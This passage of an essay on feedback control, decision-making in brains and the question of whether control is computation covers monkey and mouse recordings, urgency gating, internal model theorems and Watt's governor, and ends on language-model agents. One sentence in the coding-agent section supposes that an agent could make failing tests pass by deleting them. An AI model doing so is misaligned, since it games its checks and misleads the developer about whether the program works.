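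The 2018 study doesn't quite refute the idea of double plans, because its task was easier, with little to remember and no hurry, and Dekleva and colleagues accept that their monkeys may have used a simpler strategy. They also allow that double plans might appear after long training, though such plans may then not be a normal part of deciding. In *Uncertainty leads to persistent effects on reach representations in dorsal premotor cortex*, Dekleva, Ramkumar and colleagues (2016) gave monkeys noisy information about where to reach. When the information was less certain, PMd cells for directions the monkey did not choose were more active. The primary motor cortex, which is closer to the muscles, showed no such effect.

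The 2018 result does not fit the serial prediction very well either. PMd held a plan before the cue, instead of staying neutral until the monkey knew the answer, and that plan affected what happened next. On trials without a cue, where the monkey could reach either way, the early plan predicted its choice well. On trials with a cue, the monkeys still went to the wrong target 16 and 27 per cent of the time, and in over 90 per cent of those errors they had stuck to or returned to their early plan. Someone who holds the serial view can reply that the monkey decided early, by guessing, and then planned that reach. That reply is fair, but it makes the view harder to test, since almost any early plan could count as an early decision.

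### Reaches that start in between

People who have to start reaching before they know which of two targets is correct often aim between them and correct their course later. Flanagan Lab's *Decision-making in action* describes such reaches as starting in the average direction of the two targets. We would expect this if the brain had prepared both movements and blended them. The paper calls the affordance competition hypothesis "influential, but largely untested".

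But aiming between the targets is also sensible. If two targets are 40 degrees apart, a reach down the middle is only 20 degrees off for either, and the correction is small. Dekleva and colleagues point out that the reach may therefore follow a single plan that the brain has designed for uncertainty. When the targets are far apart, people choose one at random and go straight to it, and both accounts can explain this too. Widely separated peaks inhibit each other instead of merging, and under a single plan, aiming for a midpoint far from both targets would help little. We therefore can't tell the two accounts apart from the path of the hand.

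*Computational mechanism underlying switching of motor actions* reports another kind of behavioural evidence. When people had to choose between two targets, they took longer to start moving than when they had one, and they were better at stopping the reach when told to. The paper proposes that competing actions weaken each other, so the chosen action takes longer to reach the level that triggers movement and is easier to cancel. The result fits the hypothesis, though anything that slows the start of a movement might also leave more time to stop it.

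### Adding up evidence or raising the urgency

Researchers also disagree about how the brain settles on a choice over time. The leading theory for decades has been evidence accumulation. The brain adds up evidence for each option as it arrives and commits when the total reaches a bound. With evidence E(t) at time t and a bound B, the animal decides when

E(1) + E(2) + … + E(t) ≥ B

In 2009 Cisek's group proposed an alternative called urgency gating. The brain keeps only a recent estimate of the evidence and multiplies it by an urgency signal, u(t), that grows as time passes. The animal decides when

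u(t) × E(t) ≥ B

In many laboratory tasks, the evidence stays the same throughout a trial, which makes the two theories almost impossible to tell apart. If E is constant, the accumulated total after t steps is E × t. If urgency grows linearly with time, so that u(t) = t, the second formula also gives E × t.

So Cisek, David Thura and others used a task in which the evidence changes, the tokens task. Fifteen tokens sit in a central circle and jump one at a time, every 200 milliseconds, to a circle on the left or right. The player has to say which side will end up with more, and can answer at any time. Unusually, the experimenter can calculate exactly how good the evidence is at each moment. If the left has L tokens and C tokens are still in the centre, the right wins as long as the left finishes with no more than seven. *Normative decision rules in changing environments* gives the probability,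 which in this notation is

P(right wins) = (1/2^C) × Σ C!/(k!(C − k)!), summed over k from 0 to the smaller of C and 7 − L

If the first three tokens all go right, the probability is 0.81. If the next three go left, it falls back to 0.5.

In trial A, the first three tokens go right and the next three go left, while in trial B the order is reversed. From the seventh token on, every token goes right in both trials. The table uses the right side's lead as a simple measure of evidence and the number of tokens moved as the urgency.

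| Tokens moved | Lead (A / B) | Accumulated lead (A / B) | Lead × urgency (A / B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 / −3 | 6 / −6 | 9 / −9 |
| 6 | 0 / 0 | 9 / −9 | 0 / 0 |
| 8 | 2 / 2 | 12 / −6 | 16 / 16 |
| 9 | 3 / 3 | 15 / −3 | 27 / 27 |
| 12 | 6 / 6 | 30 / 12 | 72 / 72 |

An accumulator with a bound of 12 answers after eight tokens in trial A but only after twelve in trial B, by which time the right side has already secured its majority. A player who uses urgency gating, with a bound of 20, answers after nine tokens in both. (Cisek's model also smooths the evidence over a short period, so a trace of the recent past remains.)

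*On the neural implementation of the speed-accuracy trade-off* reports that the urgency model could account for people's behaviour when the evidence changed, whereas the standard accumulators could not because they retained old evidence for too long. But the paper also suggests that the difference between the theories is rather small. Dividing both sides of the second formula by u(t) gives E(t) ≥ B/u(t), a bound that falls with time. An accumulator that leaks, so that old evidence fades, also responds mainly to the recent past. Urgency gating is therefore close to a leaky accumulator with a falling bound, and the remaining disagreement is about how fast the accumulator leaks.

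What the accumulator adds up also matters. The accumulator in the table adds the whole lead again after every jump. Thura and colleagues later proposed that the brain should add up only new information, which in this game is the latest jump. Under that rule, the first six jumps add up to zero in both trials, regardless of their order.

Ferrucci, Genovesio and Marcos (2021), in *The importance of urgency in decision making based on dynamic information*, object that the design of the tokens task may favour urgency. All the tokens stay in view and there is no noise, so the player doesn't need to remember anything. Accumulation is more useful when each glimpse is unreliable, as when someone judges which way a cloud of flickering dots is drifting. Averaging 25 independent glimpses reduces the error to a fifth of that from a single glimpse. More than fifty years of behavioural data support accumulation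 models, and in some recordings, cells that control eye movements reflect the quality of the evidence before they reflect the movement itself. Cisek (2023), in slides for a seminar in Barcelona, called the best-known accumulation model "a good foundation" that researchers should move beyond. William Holmes of Vanderbilt University treats urgency and leakage as separate questions, which seems sensible, since a brain could have either without the other.

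It is easier to argue for some kind of urgency than against accumulation. *Integrated neural dynamics of sensorimotor decisions and actions* describes a version of the task for monkeys in which the remaining tokens speed up after the monkey answers, jumping every 150 milliseconds in slow blocks of trials and every 50 milliseconds in fast ones. Watching the last ten tokens before answering would take 2 seconds. Answering with ten tokens left saves half a second in a slow block and a second and a half in a fast one, so the monkey has more reason to hurry in the fast blocks. *Performance-gated deliberation* builds on this by treating urgency as an opportunity cost, the reward an animal gives up by continuing to deliberate.

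Urgency gating fits the feedback-control model, since an animal that responds to the current situation can change course when the situation changes. But evidence for urgency gating doesn't show whether deciding is separate from acting, because a separate deciding stage could use an urgency signal, and competing action plans could accumulate evidence.

### A map of the whole brain

Most of these experiments recorded from one or two areas that the researchers already suspected were involved in decisions. The International Brain Laboratory, a collaboration between laboratories in Europe and the United States, gave mice a single task and recorded from almost the whole brain (Meshulam, Angelaki and colleagues, 2025, *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour*). A striped patch appears on the left or right of a screen, and the mouse turns a small wheel with its front paws to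 bring the patch to the centre. Some patches are faint, and some trials have no patch. One side is correct on 80 per cent of trials for a while, and then the other side is, so a mouse can do better than chance even when it sees no patch. The mice chose correctly 81.4 per cent of the time.

Twelve laboratories recorded from 279 brain areas by inserting 699 probes into 139 mice. They detected 621,733 units, many of which mixed signals from several neurons. Strict quality checks left 75,708 well-isolated neurons.

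Signals about the patch were fairly restricted. They appeared in the visual thalamus after about 34 milliseconds and in the primary visual cortex after about 42, then reached parts of the midbrain and hindbrain at roughly 100 to 120. Only 0.5 per cent of neurons responded differently to a patch on the left and one on the right when the researchers held other factors constant. Choice signals were more common. In the tenth of a second before the wheel moved, the activity of 4 per cent of neurons depended on which way the mouse was about to turn it. These neurons were in the cortex, thalamus, midbrain, hindbrain and cerebellum, and some of the strongest signals were outside the cortex, in the midbrain and hindbrain. Signals related to movement and reward appeared almost everywhere. The researchers could read the speed of the wheel from neural activity in 163 of the 201 areas they analysed for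 it.

The recordings count against any theory in which one small region makes the decision and passes on the result. Meshulam and colleagues say their data rule out a model in which only a few systems support the behaviour. Even after allowing for the mouse's choice, they also found visual signals in hindbrain areas that many people would have regarded as simple movement centres. These results fit Cisek's long-standing prediction that decisions are distributed across the brain.

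But the map doesn't show that competition between actions settles the choice. By the last tenth of a second before a movement, a serial brain would also have finished deciding and be sending the plan to many areas. Some of the signals may be copies of the command that let other areas prepare for its effects. The data couldn't show whether each area makes its own contribution to the decision, and in some earlier experiments, silencing areas with apparent decision signals had little effect on what the animals did. The timing analysis also pooled trials and sessions, so it has some of the weakness that Dekleva and colleagues found in the monkey studies. Averaging can make activity that jumps suddenly at a different moment on each trial look like a smooth ramp.

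Cisek is wary of reading too much into such correlations. *Affordance Competition Hypothesis*, a thread on an online forum, quotes an email in which he notes that if a signal represents whatever one can decode from it, then "heartbeat represents running speed". To find out what a choice signal does, researchers have to change it during a decision and see whether the decision changes. This applies to brain signals much the same test that Powers used on his tracking subjects.

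### Is there a deciding stage at all?

Tom James, a neuroscientist at Indiana University, goes further than Cisek. In a paper in the *Journal of Cognitive Neuroscience*, described by Nield (2026) in *A Neuroscientist Says Your Brain May Not Actually Make Decisions*, James argues that nothing in the brain corresponds to the "think" step of sense-think-act. He proposes that the feeling of deliberating and the action both come from the same neural activity, and that neither causes the other. The paper reports no experiments or brain scans, so it is a proposal about how to interpret results like those above.

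James compares the brain to a university that "decided to close early". The phrase is convenient shorthand for a series of meetings and phone calls, in which no single thing called the university made the decision. He also describes a robot with two rules, to turn towards its target and to avoid collisions. The robot ends up following the walls of a room, which looks like a strategy, although its builders gave it no system for choosing strategies. He argues that a central controller explains nothing, since one would then have to explain how the controller decides.

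The last argument works against a little person in the head, but most theories of decision-making don't need one. Two groups of cells that inhibit each other can select one worm over another without either group understanding the choice. It seems reasonable to call that a deciding mechanism. The robot is a weak analogy because James knows it has no decision system from how it was built, whereas whether the brain has one is still in dispute.

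A 2025 preprint, *Sensorimotor Mechanisms of Decisions and Actions*, sets out the same position at greater length. It claims that one can't say a decision causes an action without accepting dualism, because a decision is a mental event and only neural mechanisms move muscles. But someone who thinks a decision is a neural event, such as one plan being selected over another, can say it causes the action without believing in anything nonphysical.

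The preprint is more persuasive about which choices scientists study. A person who orders from a menu by pointing at a dish makes one choice that feels like a decision. They also make dozens of eye movements, each to one place among many, and their back muscles keep adjusting to the weight of the outstretched arm. Experiments with one stimulus and one response per trial leave out nearly all of this, and they can hardly contradict the idea that stimuli come first and responses follow. James recommends studying choices in changing, realistic settings. His argument is easiest to accept for such quick choices, and the preprint explicitly excludes tasks that require prolonged reasoning, imagining or problem-solving.

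## Whether controllers need internal models, and whether control is computation

Recordings can show when a plan appears in the brain, but they don't show whether the brain also uses an internal model to predict what the plan will do. Whether a brain that works by feedback control is computing at all is a separate question. A digital thermostat computes without modelling the weather, and a clockwork model of the planets predicts where Mars will be without running a program. People often confuse the two questions because those who call the brain a computer usually also think it contains a model of the world.

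### Predicting the result of a command

A forward model is an internal model that predicts the result of a command the brain has just sent. It is useful mainly because the senses are slow. A car on a motorway travels more than 5 metres in the 180 milliseconds or so that a correction takes to get round the tracking loop, so a driver who steered by sight alone, without predicting, would be steering for a place the car had already left.

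A forward model stops a delayed loop from correcting the same error twice, because it keeps track of corrections whose effects have not shown up yet. Let x(t) be the error at step t and u(t) the correction, so that x(t+1) = x(t) + u(t). A controller whose information is one step old sees only x(t−1). But it also has a record of its last command, so it can work out the present error and cancel that:

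x̂(t) = x(t−1) + u(t−1)

u(t) = −x̂(t)

The table follows an error of 10 that appears at step 0.

| Controller with information one step old | Error at steps 0 to 5 |
|---|---|
| No forward model | 10, 10, 0, −10, −10, 0 |
| Accurate forward model | 10, 10, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Forward model that underestimates its commands | 10, 10, −5, −5, 2.5, 2.5 |

In the last row, each command has one and a half times the effect that the forward model predicts, and the error still fades. The error would fade as long as commands had less than twice the predicted effect, so even a poor forward model can be useful. The model doesn't help with a sudden gust of wind, because the controller detects the gust a step late with or without the model.

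Something similar may happen in perception. *Predictive Coding with Neural Transmission Delays* considers a brain whose visual areas extrapolate the path of a moving object, so that they represent its current position rather than an earlier one. If the object unexpectedly turns or vanishes, these areas go on extrapolating "into a future that never comes to pass" until signals of the change reach them, which takes longest for the higher areas. The paper links this to visual illusions people experience when motion changes without warning.

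Since both predictions and senses can be wrong, the best estimate usually combines them, with more weight on the more reliable one. Suppose a forward model predicts that a moving hand is at 30 centimetres, with a typical error of 2, and vision indicates 33, with a typical error of 1. The usual rule weights each figure by one over the square of its typical error, here 1/4 and 1, which gives an estimate of 32.4 centimetres. Clark's *Surfing Uncertainty* discusses forward models under the heading "Finessing Time".

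### Correcting only the errors that matter

Optimal feedback control is a theory of movement that combines such an estimate with a cost, typically a mixture of error and effort. At each moment, the controller makes the correction with the lowest expected cost. It therefore corrects only errors that affect the task.

Suppose a person has to press on two sensors, one with each index finger, with a total force of 10 newtons. If the fingers press with 6 and 4, the total is right and no correction is needed. A controller that held each finger at 5 would correct both for no benefit, and because muscle commands are noisy, it might well make the total less accurate. If the fingers press with 6 and 5, the total is 1 newton too high. If effort grows with the square of a correction, taking half a newton off each finger requires half as much effort (0.25 + 0.25) as taking a whole newton off one of them.

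So the theory predicts that each finger's force will vary a good deal while the total hardly varies. Powers's theory predicts this too, because in it the total is the controlled variable and nothing holds either finger at a particular force.

The theories differ more over where the strength of a correction comes from. Take a single error x, a correction u, and a cost of (x + u)² + ru², where r is the price of effort. The cost is lowest when

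u = −x/(1 + r)

With r = 0.25, the controller should correct 80 per cent of the error. Calculating that figure requires a model, because the formula assumes that a correction of 1 changes the error by 1. But the controller itself needs no model to multiply the error by 0.8, and evolution or practice could have found 0.8 by trial and error. A person's movements may therefore fit optimal feedback control very well even if the person uses no model while moving. The case for an internal model in the brain depends on the prediction half of the theory, which deals with delay.

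### Proofs that a controller must contain a model

Some theorists have tried to prove, without studying brains, that anything that controls well must contain a model. The best-known attempt is the good regulator theorem, from Conant and Ashby's *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (1970). Conant and Ashby argued that any regulator that is "maximally both successful and simple" must have the same structure as the system it regulates. Engineers had until then treated making a model as optional.

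In their set-up, the system is in one of several states, the regulator picks an action, and the two together fix an outcome. The regulator succeeds when outcomes vary as little as possible, as measured by entropy. For example, a heating system might run high on cold days, low on mild days and not at all on warm ones, so that the room is always at 20 degrees. If it chose at random between low and high on mild days, the temperature would vary more. The best regulator can therefore use one action for each state, and dropping needless alternatives makes it as simple as possible. The "model" is the resulting table, which matches each state with an action.

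This is a weak sense of "model". Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) point out in *General agents contain world models* that the table could match every state with the same action. A heater that never changes its setting would then count as a model of the weather, if no other setting gave steadier results. Low entropy is also an odd measure of success, since a room always at 5 degrees does as well on it as one always at 20. The theorem still has supporters. JOPRO's *Royal Society Philosophical Transactions A* (2026) announces an article by Bradly Alicea and colleagues and presents it as a cybernetic foundation for the current debate about world models.

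B. A. Francis and W. M. Wonham's internal model principle, from 1976, concerns feedback loops more directly. A loop whose output is proportional to its error always leaves a small error behind, but a loop that accumulates its error over time can do better. Let the output change at each step by −k times the perceived error p, where p is the output plus an outside push d:

o(t+1) = o(t) − k·p(t)

p(t) = o(t) + d(t)

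If the push is constant, the output stops changing only when p is exactly zero. Like the push, the accumulator then holds a steady value with no error to drive it. If the push grows by 2 millimetres per step, the output has to change by 2 millimetres per step to keep up, which requires a lasting error of 4 millimetres when k = 0.5. Removing that error requires a second accumulator, which can keep the output changing at a steady rate by itself. Cancelling a rhythmic push requires a part that can oscillate at the same frequency.

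Under Francis and Wonham's principle, a loop that completely cancels a class of disturbances, and keeps doing so when other parts of the system change slightly, must contain something that can generate the same kind of signal. Wikipedia contrasts this with the classical feedback loop, which has no explicit model of what it controls, though it may have an implicit one. The principle may explain how people can follow a regularly repeating target with little or no lag, if something in them can produce the rhythm on its own. But the principle requires only a model of the disturbance's pattern, not of the body or the world. For a constant push, that model is a single accumulator, which few people would ordinarily call a model.

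### Reading a model out of an agent's choices

Richens and colleagues at Google DeepMind wanted a stronger result. They asked whether an agent could meet a wide range of goals by continually sensing and acting, without building representations. In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks had proposed that intelligent behaviour can emerge this way, and that the world is its own best model.

*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) criticizes the loose use of the term "world model", which people apply to anything from a learned simulator to a program that generates video. Richens and colleagues use it to mean a table that gives, for each state of the world and each action, the probability of ending up in each possible next state. They proved that an observer can work out this table, approximately, from the choices of any agent that is good enough at achieving long sequences of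 goals.

In the proof, an observer offers the agent dilemmas. Suppose a robot can press a button that opens a door 70 per cent of the time, a figure the observer doesn't know. The robot must turn left or right, then press the button ten times. It succeeds if it turned left and the door opens at most six times, or if it turned right and the door opens more than six times. A capable robot turns right, because that gives it a 65 per cent chance of success, compared with 35 per cent for turning left. The observer then changes "six" to "seven". Turning left now has a 62 per cent chance of success, so the robot turns left. From this switch, the observer can infer that the button works between about 65 and 74 per cent of the time. With a hundred presses and a switch at 70, the range would narrow to between 69.4 and 70.4 per cent.

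Real agents make mistakes, so the theorem allows for a failure rate δ. The agent must reach each goal at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent would. If n is the largest number of steps in its goals and P is the true probability, the error in the observer's estimate is at most

√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

For P = 0.7, δ = 0.1 and n = 101, this bound is about 0.07. An agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best one gives the same bound at n = 901. An agent can therefore fail most of the time and still have to contain an accurate model, if its goals are long enough. The guarantee is weak for rare events. When P = 0.01, with δ = 0.1 and n = 101, the bound is about 0.015, which is larger than P itself.

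The theorem also assumes that the world has a finite number of states, that the agent can get from any state to any other, that the transition probabilities never change, and that the agent sees the whole state and never chooses at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that randomise, as long as δ is below one half, and to worlds that the agent sees only in part. Richens and colleagues tested their method on simulated agents in a random world with 20 states and 5 actions. These agents failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumption, but the recovered table still became more accurate as the agents learned to handle longer sequences.

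The theorem proves that the information is in the agent's choices. As Richens and colleagues say, it doesn't prove that the agent uses the information to plan. A list giving the right action for every goal and every history would contain a world model in this sense without predicting anything. But Cifuentes notes that the number of goals grows doubly exponentially with their length, so no brain or computer could store such a list for long goals. Something more compact has to produce the choices, and a predictive model is the obvious candidate, though the proof doesn't rule out others.

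### Thermostats and fielders

None of these results implies that a thermostat needs a model. The good regulator theorem covers only the best possible regulators, and a thermostat isn't one, because it acts only after the temperature has drifted. The internal model principle covers only loops that remove an error completely, and an ordinary thermostat lets the room temperature swing by a degree or so. Richens's theorem covers agents that can meet many different long goals. A thermostat has one goal, which is to keep the room near a set temperature. Its owner can change the setting but can't give it a goal such as making the room warm twice and then cold more than three times.

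Richens and colleagues proved a second theorem for agents that look only one step ahead. Such an agent can perform perfectly even though we can learn nothing about the probabilities from its choices. It needs to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely. If pressing the button is more likely to open the door than pushing the door is, the agent presses the button, whether that works 70 per cent of the time or 20.

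Like the thermostat, the fielder's loop for cancelling optical acceleration needs no model, because it has a single goal and reacts to what the fielder sees now. But the fielder can also plan a journey home or play chess, and the theorem is about that sort of competence. If the theorem's assumptions roughly hold for people, the fielder has a world model. Only experiments on catching can settle whether the fielder uses that model to catch.

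Warren Mansell and other supporters of Powers's theory reply that much apparent prediction comes from control without prediction. An example from ecological psychology, the study of how animals perceive opportunities for action, shows how this could work. Kelty-Stephen and colleagues define tau as the inverse of the relative rate at which a gap closes. If a car is 40 metres from a parked lorry and approaching at 10 metres per second, the gap is closing by a quarter of its length per second, so tau is 4 seconds. The lorry's image in the driver's eye is also growing by a quarter per second, so the driver can get tau from the image alone, without knowing the distance or the speed. A driver who brakes whenever tau falls to 4 seconds seems to have calculated the moment of impact, but may only be responding to how fast the image is growing.

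The reply is sound, but in simple cases it comes close to being a matter of words. Take a loop that responds to its error x plus T times the error's rate of change:

x + T·(dx/dt)

This is also a forecast of the error T seconds from now, if it keeps changing at the same rate. No experiment on that loop can decide whether it senses position and speed or makes a prediction, because both descriptions give the same formula. Sensing and prediction can be told apart when the input stops. Willie Mays ran with his back to the ball, and dragonflies turn their heads too quickly to be reacting to what they have seen. Tau can't explain either case, because it has to be sensed at the time. So the reply removes some of the evidence for internal models, but not cases like these, which matter most.

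### Watt's governor

The question of whether control is computation has its own standard example, a device for steam engines that people usually attribute to James Watt. The engine's flywheel has to turn at a constant speed although the load and the boiler pressure vary. A vertical spindle turns with the flywheel and carries two hinged arms, each with a metal ball at the end. When the engine speeds up, the balls swing outwards and upwards, and a linkage closes the throttle valve. When it slows down, the balls drop and the valve opens.

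In 1992 the philosopher Tim van Gelder compared this device with a program for the same job, and Wheeler sets out the comparison in detail. The program measures the flywheel's speed and compares it with the desired speed. If they differ, it measures the steam pressure, calculates how much the pressure should change and how far to turn the valve, turns it, and starts again. It needs a speedometer, a pressure gauge, parts that do the calculations, and a way to keep the steps in order. Watt's governor has none of these parts and doesn't work in separate steps. Its arms rise while the valve closes, and it never finishes measuring and starts calculating. Van Gelder concluded that the governor neither represents anything nor computes, and that minds may be more like the governor than like the program.

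The obvious objection is that the angle of the arms represents the speed of the engine. At a steady speed, it does correspond to it. For arms of length l on a spindle turning at ω radians per second, the angle θ from the vertical satisfies

cos θ = g/(lω²)

With arms 30 centimetres long, the angle is about 48 degrees at 7 radians per second and 59 degrees at 8. Van Gelder answered that this correspondence fails just when the governor must correct the speed. If the load suddenly drops and the speed jumps from 7 to 8, the arms are still near 48 degrees for a moment. He also answered that the angle controls the speed as well as following it, whereas a simple signal would only be an effect of it.

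The philosopher William Bechtel replied that the arms do represent speed, because their function is to make the speed available to the valve. This seems right in the ordinary sense of "represent": a thermometer that takes a minute to respond still represents the temperature, and a speedometer represents a car's speed even though the driver uses it to change that speed. But this kind of representation is limited, because the arms can stand only for the speed of the engine they are attached to, now or a moment ago. A person in a furniture shop, by contrast, can think about a living room several miles away.

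Van Gelder's program is also more elaborate than it needs to be. It could skip measuring the steam pressure and close the valve in proportion to the excess speed. Wheeler grants this, but answers that even the shorter program has separate steps that pass representations along. For Wheeler, the issue is whether Watt's device is running a program, not whether a program could govern an engine. Van Gelder accepted that the governor computes in a looser sense, since it turns engine speeds into valve openings according to a mathematical function. Wheeler thinks this sense is too weak to explain anything about minds. A falling stone also computes in this sense, because the distance it has fallen is a function of time.

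Wheeler prefers to describe the governor and the engine as coupled, meaning that the engine's speed determines how the arms move and the position of the arms determines how the engine's speed changes. Differential equations describe the pair better than a list of instructions does. This description also suits the feedback-control model, whether or not one accepts Bechtel's point.

### Programs that never finish

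A program can be a feedback controller. The chip in a digital cruise control reads the speed, subtracts it from the reference value, multiplies the result by a gain, sets the throttle and starts again, perhaps a hundred times a second. Each pass is a small computation of the kind Turing described, but the whole drive is harder to describe that way.

A Turing machine that halts has its entire input on the tape before it starts. A cruise controller's throttle settings affect the speeds its sensor reports next, so its later inputs don't exist until it has acted. After a drive, an engineer could write the reported speeds on a tape, and a Turing machine could compute every throttle setting from them and halt. But if the engineer doubled the gain and ran the machine on the same tape, the new throttle settings would be ones that would have produced different speeds from those on the tape.

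Theories of interactive computation deal with this by bringing back the outside operator, whom Turing set aside along with his choice machines. A persistent Turing machine, for example, reads an input, computes an output, and then waits for the next input, keeping its memory from all earlier rounds. A program of this kind could respond to each input with the number of inputs received so far. It would give a different output each time it received the same input, so no function from single inputs to outputs describes it. A description has to cover whole sequences of inputs and outputs, in which later inputs may depend on earlier outputs.

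This describes a controller better, but it doesn't make the machine more powerful in the sense that mattered to Turing. An ordinary Turing machine could still carry out each round, and if the surroundings follow rules that a program can simulate, a single Turing machine can simulate the controller and its surroundings together. Interactive computation also leaves out time, at least in this basic form. The persistent machine can wait any length of time between rounds, but a cruise control that took ten seconds over each pass would be useless on a hill, even if its arithmetic were correct. Van Gelder counted timing among the main differences between his governors, and it is perhaps the most practical of them.

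Simulating a controller also differs from being one. A simulated cruise control in a simulated car does not hold a real car at 65 miles per hour, just as a simulated storm makes nothing wet. But connecting the simulated cruise control to a real speed sensor and throttle would make it control a real car, while no such connection would make the simulated storm produce rain. Control depends on how a system's outputs affect its inputs, and many materials, including silicon, can provide that relationship. If the sensor is disconnected, the program still follows the same rules but no longer controls anything.

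### The debate about brains

The 2022 collection by Kelty-Stephen and colleagues contains proposals from eight groups, who agree that the computer metaphor has problems but not on what should replace it. Cisek proposes that the brain is a control system, meaning a physical system that regulates its own inputs. Others compare the brain to a fractal antenna or to dissipative structures, which are forms like whirlpools that last only while energy flows through them. One proposal, "radical embodied computation", keeps the word "computation" but changes its meaning. Under Cisek's definition, the chip in the cruise control is part of a control system just as the arms of Watt's governor are, so his proposal doesn't by itself rule out computing.

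The collection's introduction goes further, arguing that it is probably circular to explain intelligence by saying that the brain "computes". This criticism is fair when applied to the bare statement, but less fair when applied to a specific model, such as two groups of cells that suppress each other, because such a model can turn out to be wrong. The collection also raises the possibility that some brain functions are noncomputable. If this means that no Turing machine could even approximate them, it is a very large claim. Feedback does not support it, because a program can approximate the equations of the tracking task or the governor as closely as anyone needs.

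Richards and Lillicrap's view that the dispute is about definitions fits the governor well. Van Gelder and Bechtel agreed about how its arms and valve move, and van Gelder himself accepted one sense of "compute" while rejecting another. The view fits the brain less well, because nobody knows the brain's mechanism in the same detail. Choosing a definition of "computation" won't reveal whether the brain has separate stages that pass representations to one another.

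The podcast Brain Inspired discussed the subject repeatedly in late 2026. In October, Raginsky and the host, Paul Middlebrooks, discussed several cybernetic approaches to control. The Transmitter lists what artificial intelligence is missing and what principles underlie biological autonomy among their topics. In November, The Transmitter's *What makes computation possible in brains?* (2026) featured Nima Dehghani, who tries to explain how computation can arise in physical systems at all. On 2 December, The Transmitter's *Brains aren’t computational machines, so what are they?* (2026) had the neuroscientists Luiz Pessoa and Xaq Pitkow and the philosopher Luis Favela, a contributor to the 2022 collection, debate whether brain activity should be called "computation" at all.

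Pitkow's research takes computation as its starting point. In an interview with Middlebrooks (2025), *Xaq Pitkow shares his principles for studying cognition in our imperfect brains*, he describes a method called inverse rational control. An animal in an experiment often behaves badly by the experimenter's standards, but it may be doing the best it can with mistaken assumptions, for instance about how often a reward appears. The researcher looks for the assumptions that would make its behaviour sensible. This resembles a variation that Richens and colleagues describe, in which the agent performs well according to its own model, and the observer recovers that model instead of the true one. The weakness is that some set of odd beliefs could probably make almost any behaviour look sensible. The method is convincing when the beliefs inferred from one task predict what the animal does in another.

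### What remains in dispute once the terms are fixed

Suppose everyone agrees to say that a system computes if a program could do what it does, and that it has an internal model only if it can predict something it isn't currently sensing. Then brains and governors both compute almost by definition, and very little follows from that. The remaining disagreements are about how particular behaviours work.

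Pitkow distinguishes explanations that agree on everything researchers have tested so far from explanations that would agree on any test. In the tracking task, a person holds a cursor still against a computer's push. One simulated person moves the handle by 50 times the visible error. Another somehow knows the size of the push and moves the handle by 98 per cent of it in the opposite direction. For a push of 10 millimetres, both move the handle 9.8 millimetres, and any record of pushes and movements would fit both. If the handle is then changed to move the cursor twice as far, the first person moves it about 5 millimetres and keeps the cursor within 0.1 millimetres of the mark. The second still moves it 9.8 millimetres and sends the cursor 9.6 millimetres past the mark. Whether a person uses feedback or calculates the movement in advance is therefore a factual question, whichever of the two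 one calls computation.

Experimenters can likewise test whether a fielder, a dragonfly or a monkey uses an internal model for a given movement, either by hiding the target or by changing what the model would predict. The answer may well differ from one movement to the next. The theorems make it likely that animals with many long-range goals have such a model, but they don't show which movements use it.

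People who agree on all of this can still disagree about where a controller's reference values come from. According to Brain Inspired's *BI 119 Henry Yin*, Yin thinks most applications of control theory to biology wrongly treat the reference value as something the experimenter supplies. Nobody sets a person's body temperature to 37 degrees the way a homeowner sets a thermostat to 20.

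## Language models that learn from records and act in loops

People supply a language model's reference values, so these values are easier to trace to their source than an animal's. The feedback loops are harder to locate, because the same model can run with or without one.

A language model is a neural network that receives text and gives a probability for each token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. Given "the cat sat on the", it might assign "mat" a probability of 40 per cent and "floor" 10 per cent. A single pass through the network fits the input-computation-output model exactly. The software around the network then picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the network again on the longer text.

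When a language model generates text, each output becomes part of the next input. This is a loop, but it is hardly feedback control, because nothing outside the model changes the text between steps and the model can correct only its own mistakes. Turing's clerk is in the same position when he reads the notes he left himself.

Before anyone uses a language model, its developers pretrain it on a huge record of what people have written. At each point in the text, the network assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens, and the training program adjusts the network to make the actual next token more likely. Suppose the text reads "the capital of Australia is Canberra" and the network gives "Sydney" a higher probability. The adjustment makes "Canberra" more likely in future. The text continues from "Canberra" whatever the network predicted, so nothing the model does in pretraining changes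 what it sees. Pretraining does involve a feedback loop, but the controller is the training program, which reduces the prediction error by changing the network.

### A coding agent

An agent is a language model plus software that carries out some of what the model writes. Suppose a developer gives an agent a program that fails 3 of its 40 tests, each of which runs part of the program and checks the result. The model reads the code and writes a change. The software applies the change, runs the tests and adds the results to the text the model reads. Two tests still fail, and an error message shows a date in the wrong format. The agent rewrites the part that reads dates, runs the tests again, and continues until all 40 pass.

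The loop is now closed. The controlled variable is the number of failing tests, and its reference value is zero. The disturbances include another programmer's edits to the same files and an update to a library that the program uses. The agent doesn't have to foresee these disturbances as long as they show up as failing tests, just as the driver in the crosswind doesn't have to measure the wind.

The developer set the reference value by writing the tests and asking the agent to make them pass. The agent sets smaller goals for itself, such as getting the program to accept two date formats, which resembles Powers's hierarchy of loops. People also set the top-level goals in AI research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes agents taking on increasingly complex tasks at the company while its staff still choose the research priorities and decide which results to pursue.

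The agent resembles a thermostat only in part. Each edit is a guess about what caused a failure, and a bad guess can make more tests fail. The agent's correction therefore isn't proportional to the error, and it has no gain in the usual sense. The agent also usually stops when no tests fail, while a thermostat continues to monitor the temperature after reaching its target.

Powers claimed that a control system controls what it senses. The agent in this loop senses only the number of failing tests, so it can bring that number to zero either by repairing the program, as the developer wanted, or by deleting the three failing tests.

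### Mistaking a guess for evidence

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) showed that a model pretrained on many examples of people acting well can predict those people perfectly and still fail to act well itself.

In their example, one of two boxes holds a prize and the other a frog, and both arrangements are equally likely. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model learns from records that show which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not what the expert knew.

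The model works well as long as it only watches. Before the expert acts, it gives each box a probability of 0.5. If the expert opens box 1, the model can be certain that the prize is there:

P(prize in 1 | expert opens 1) = (1 × 0.5) / (1 × 0.5 + 0 × 0.5) = 1

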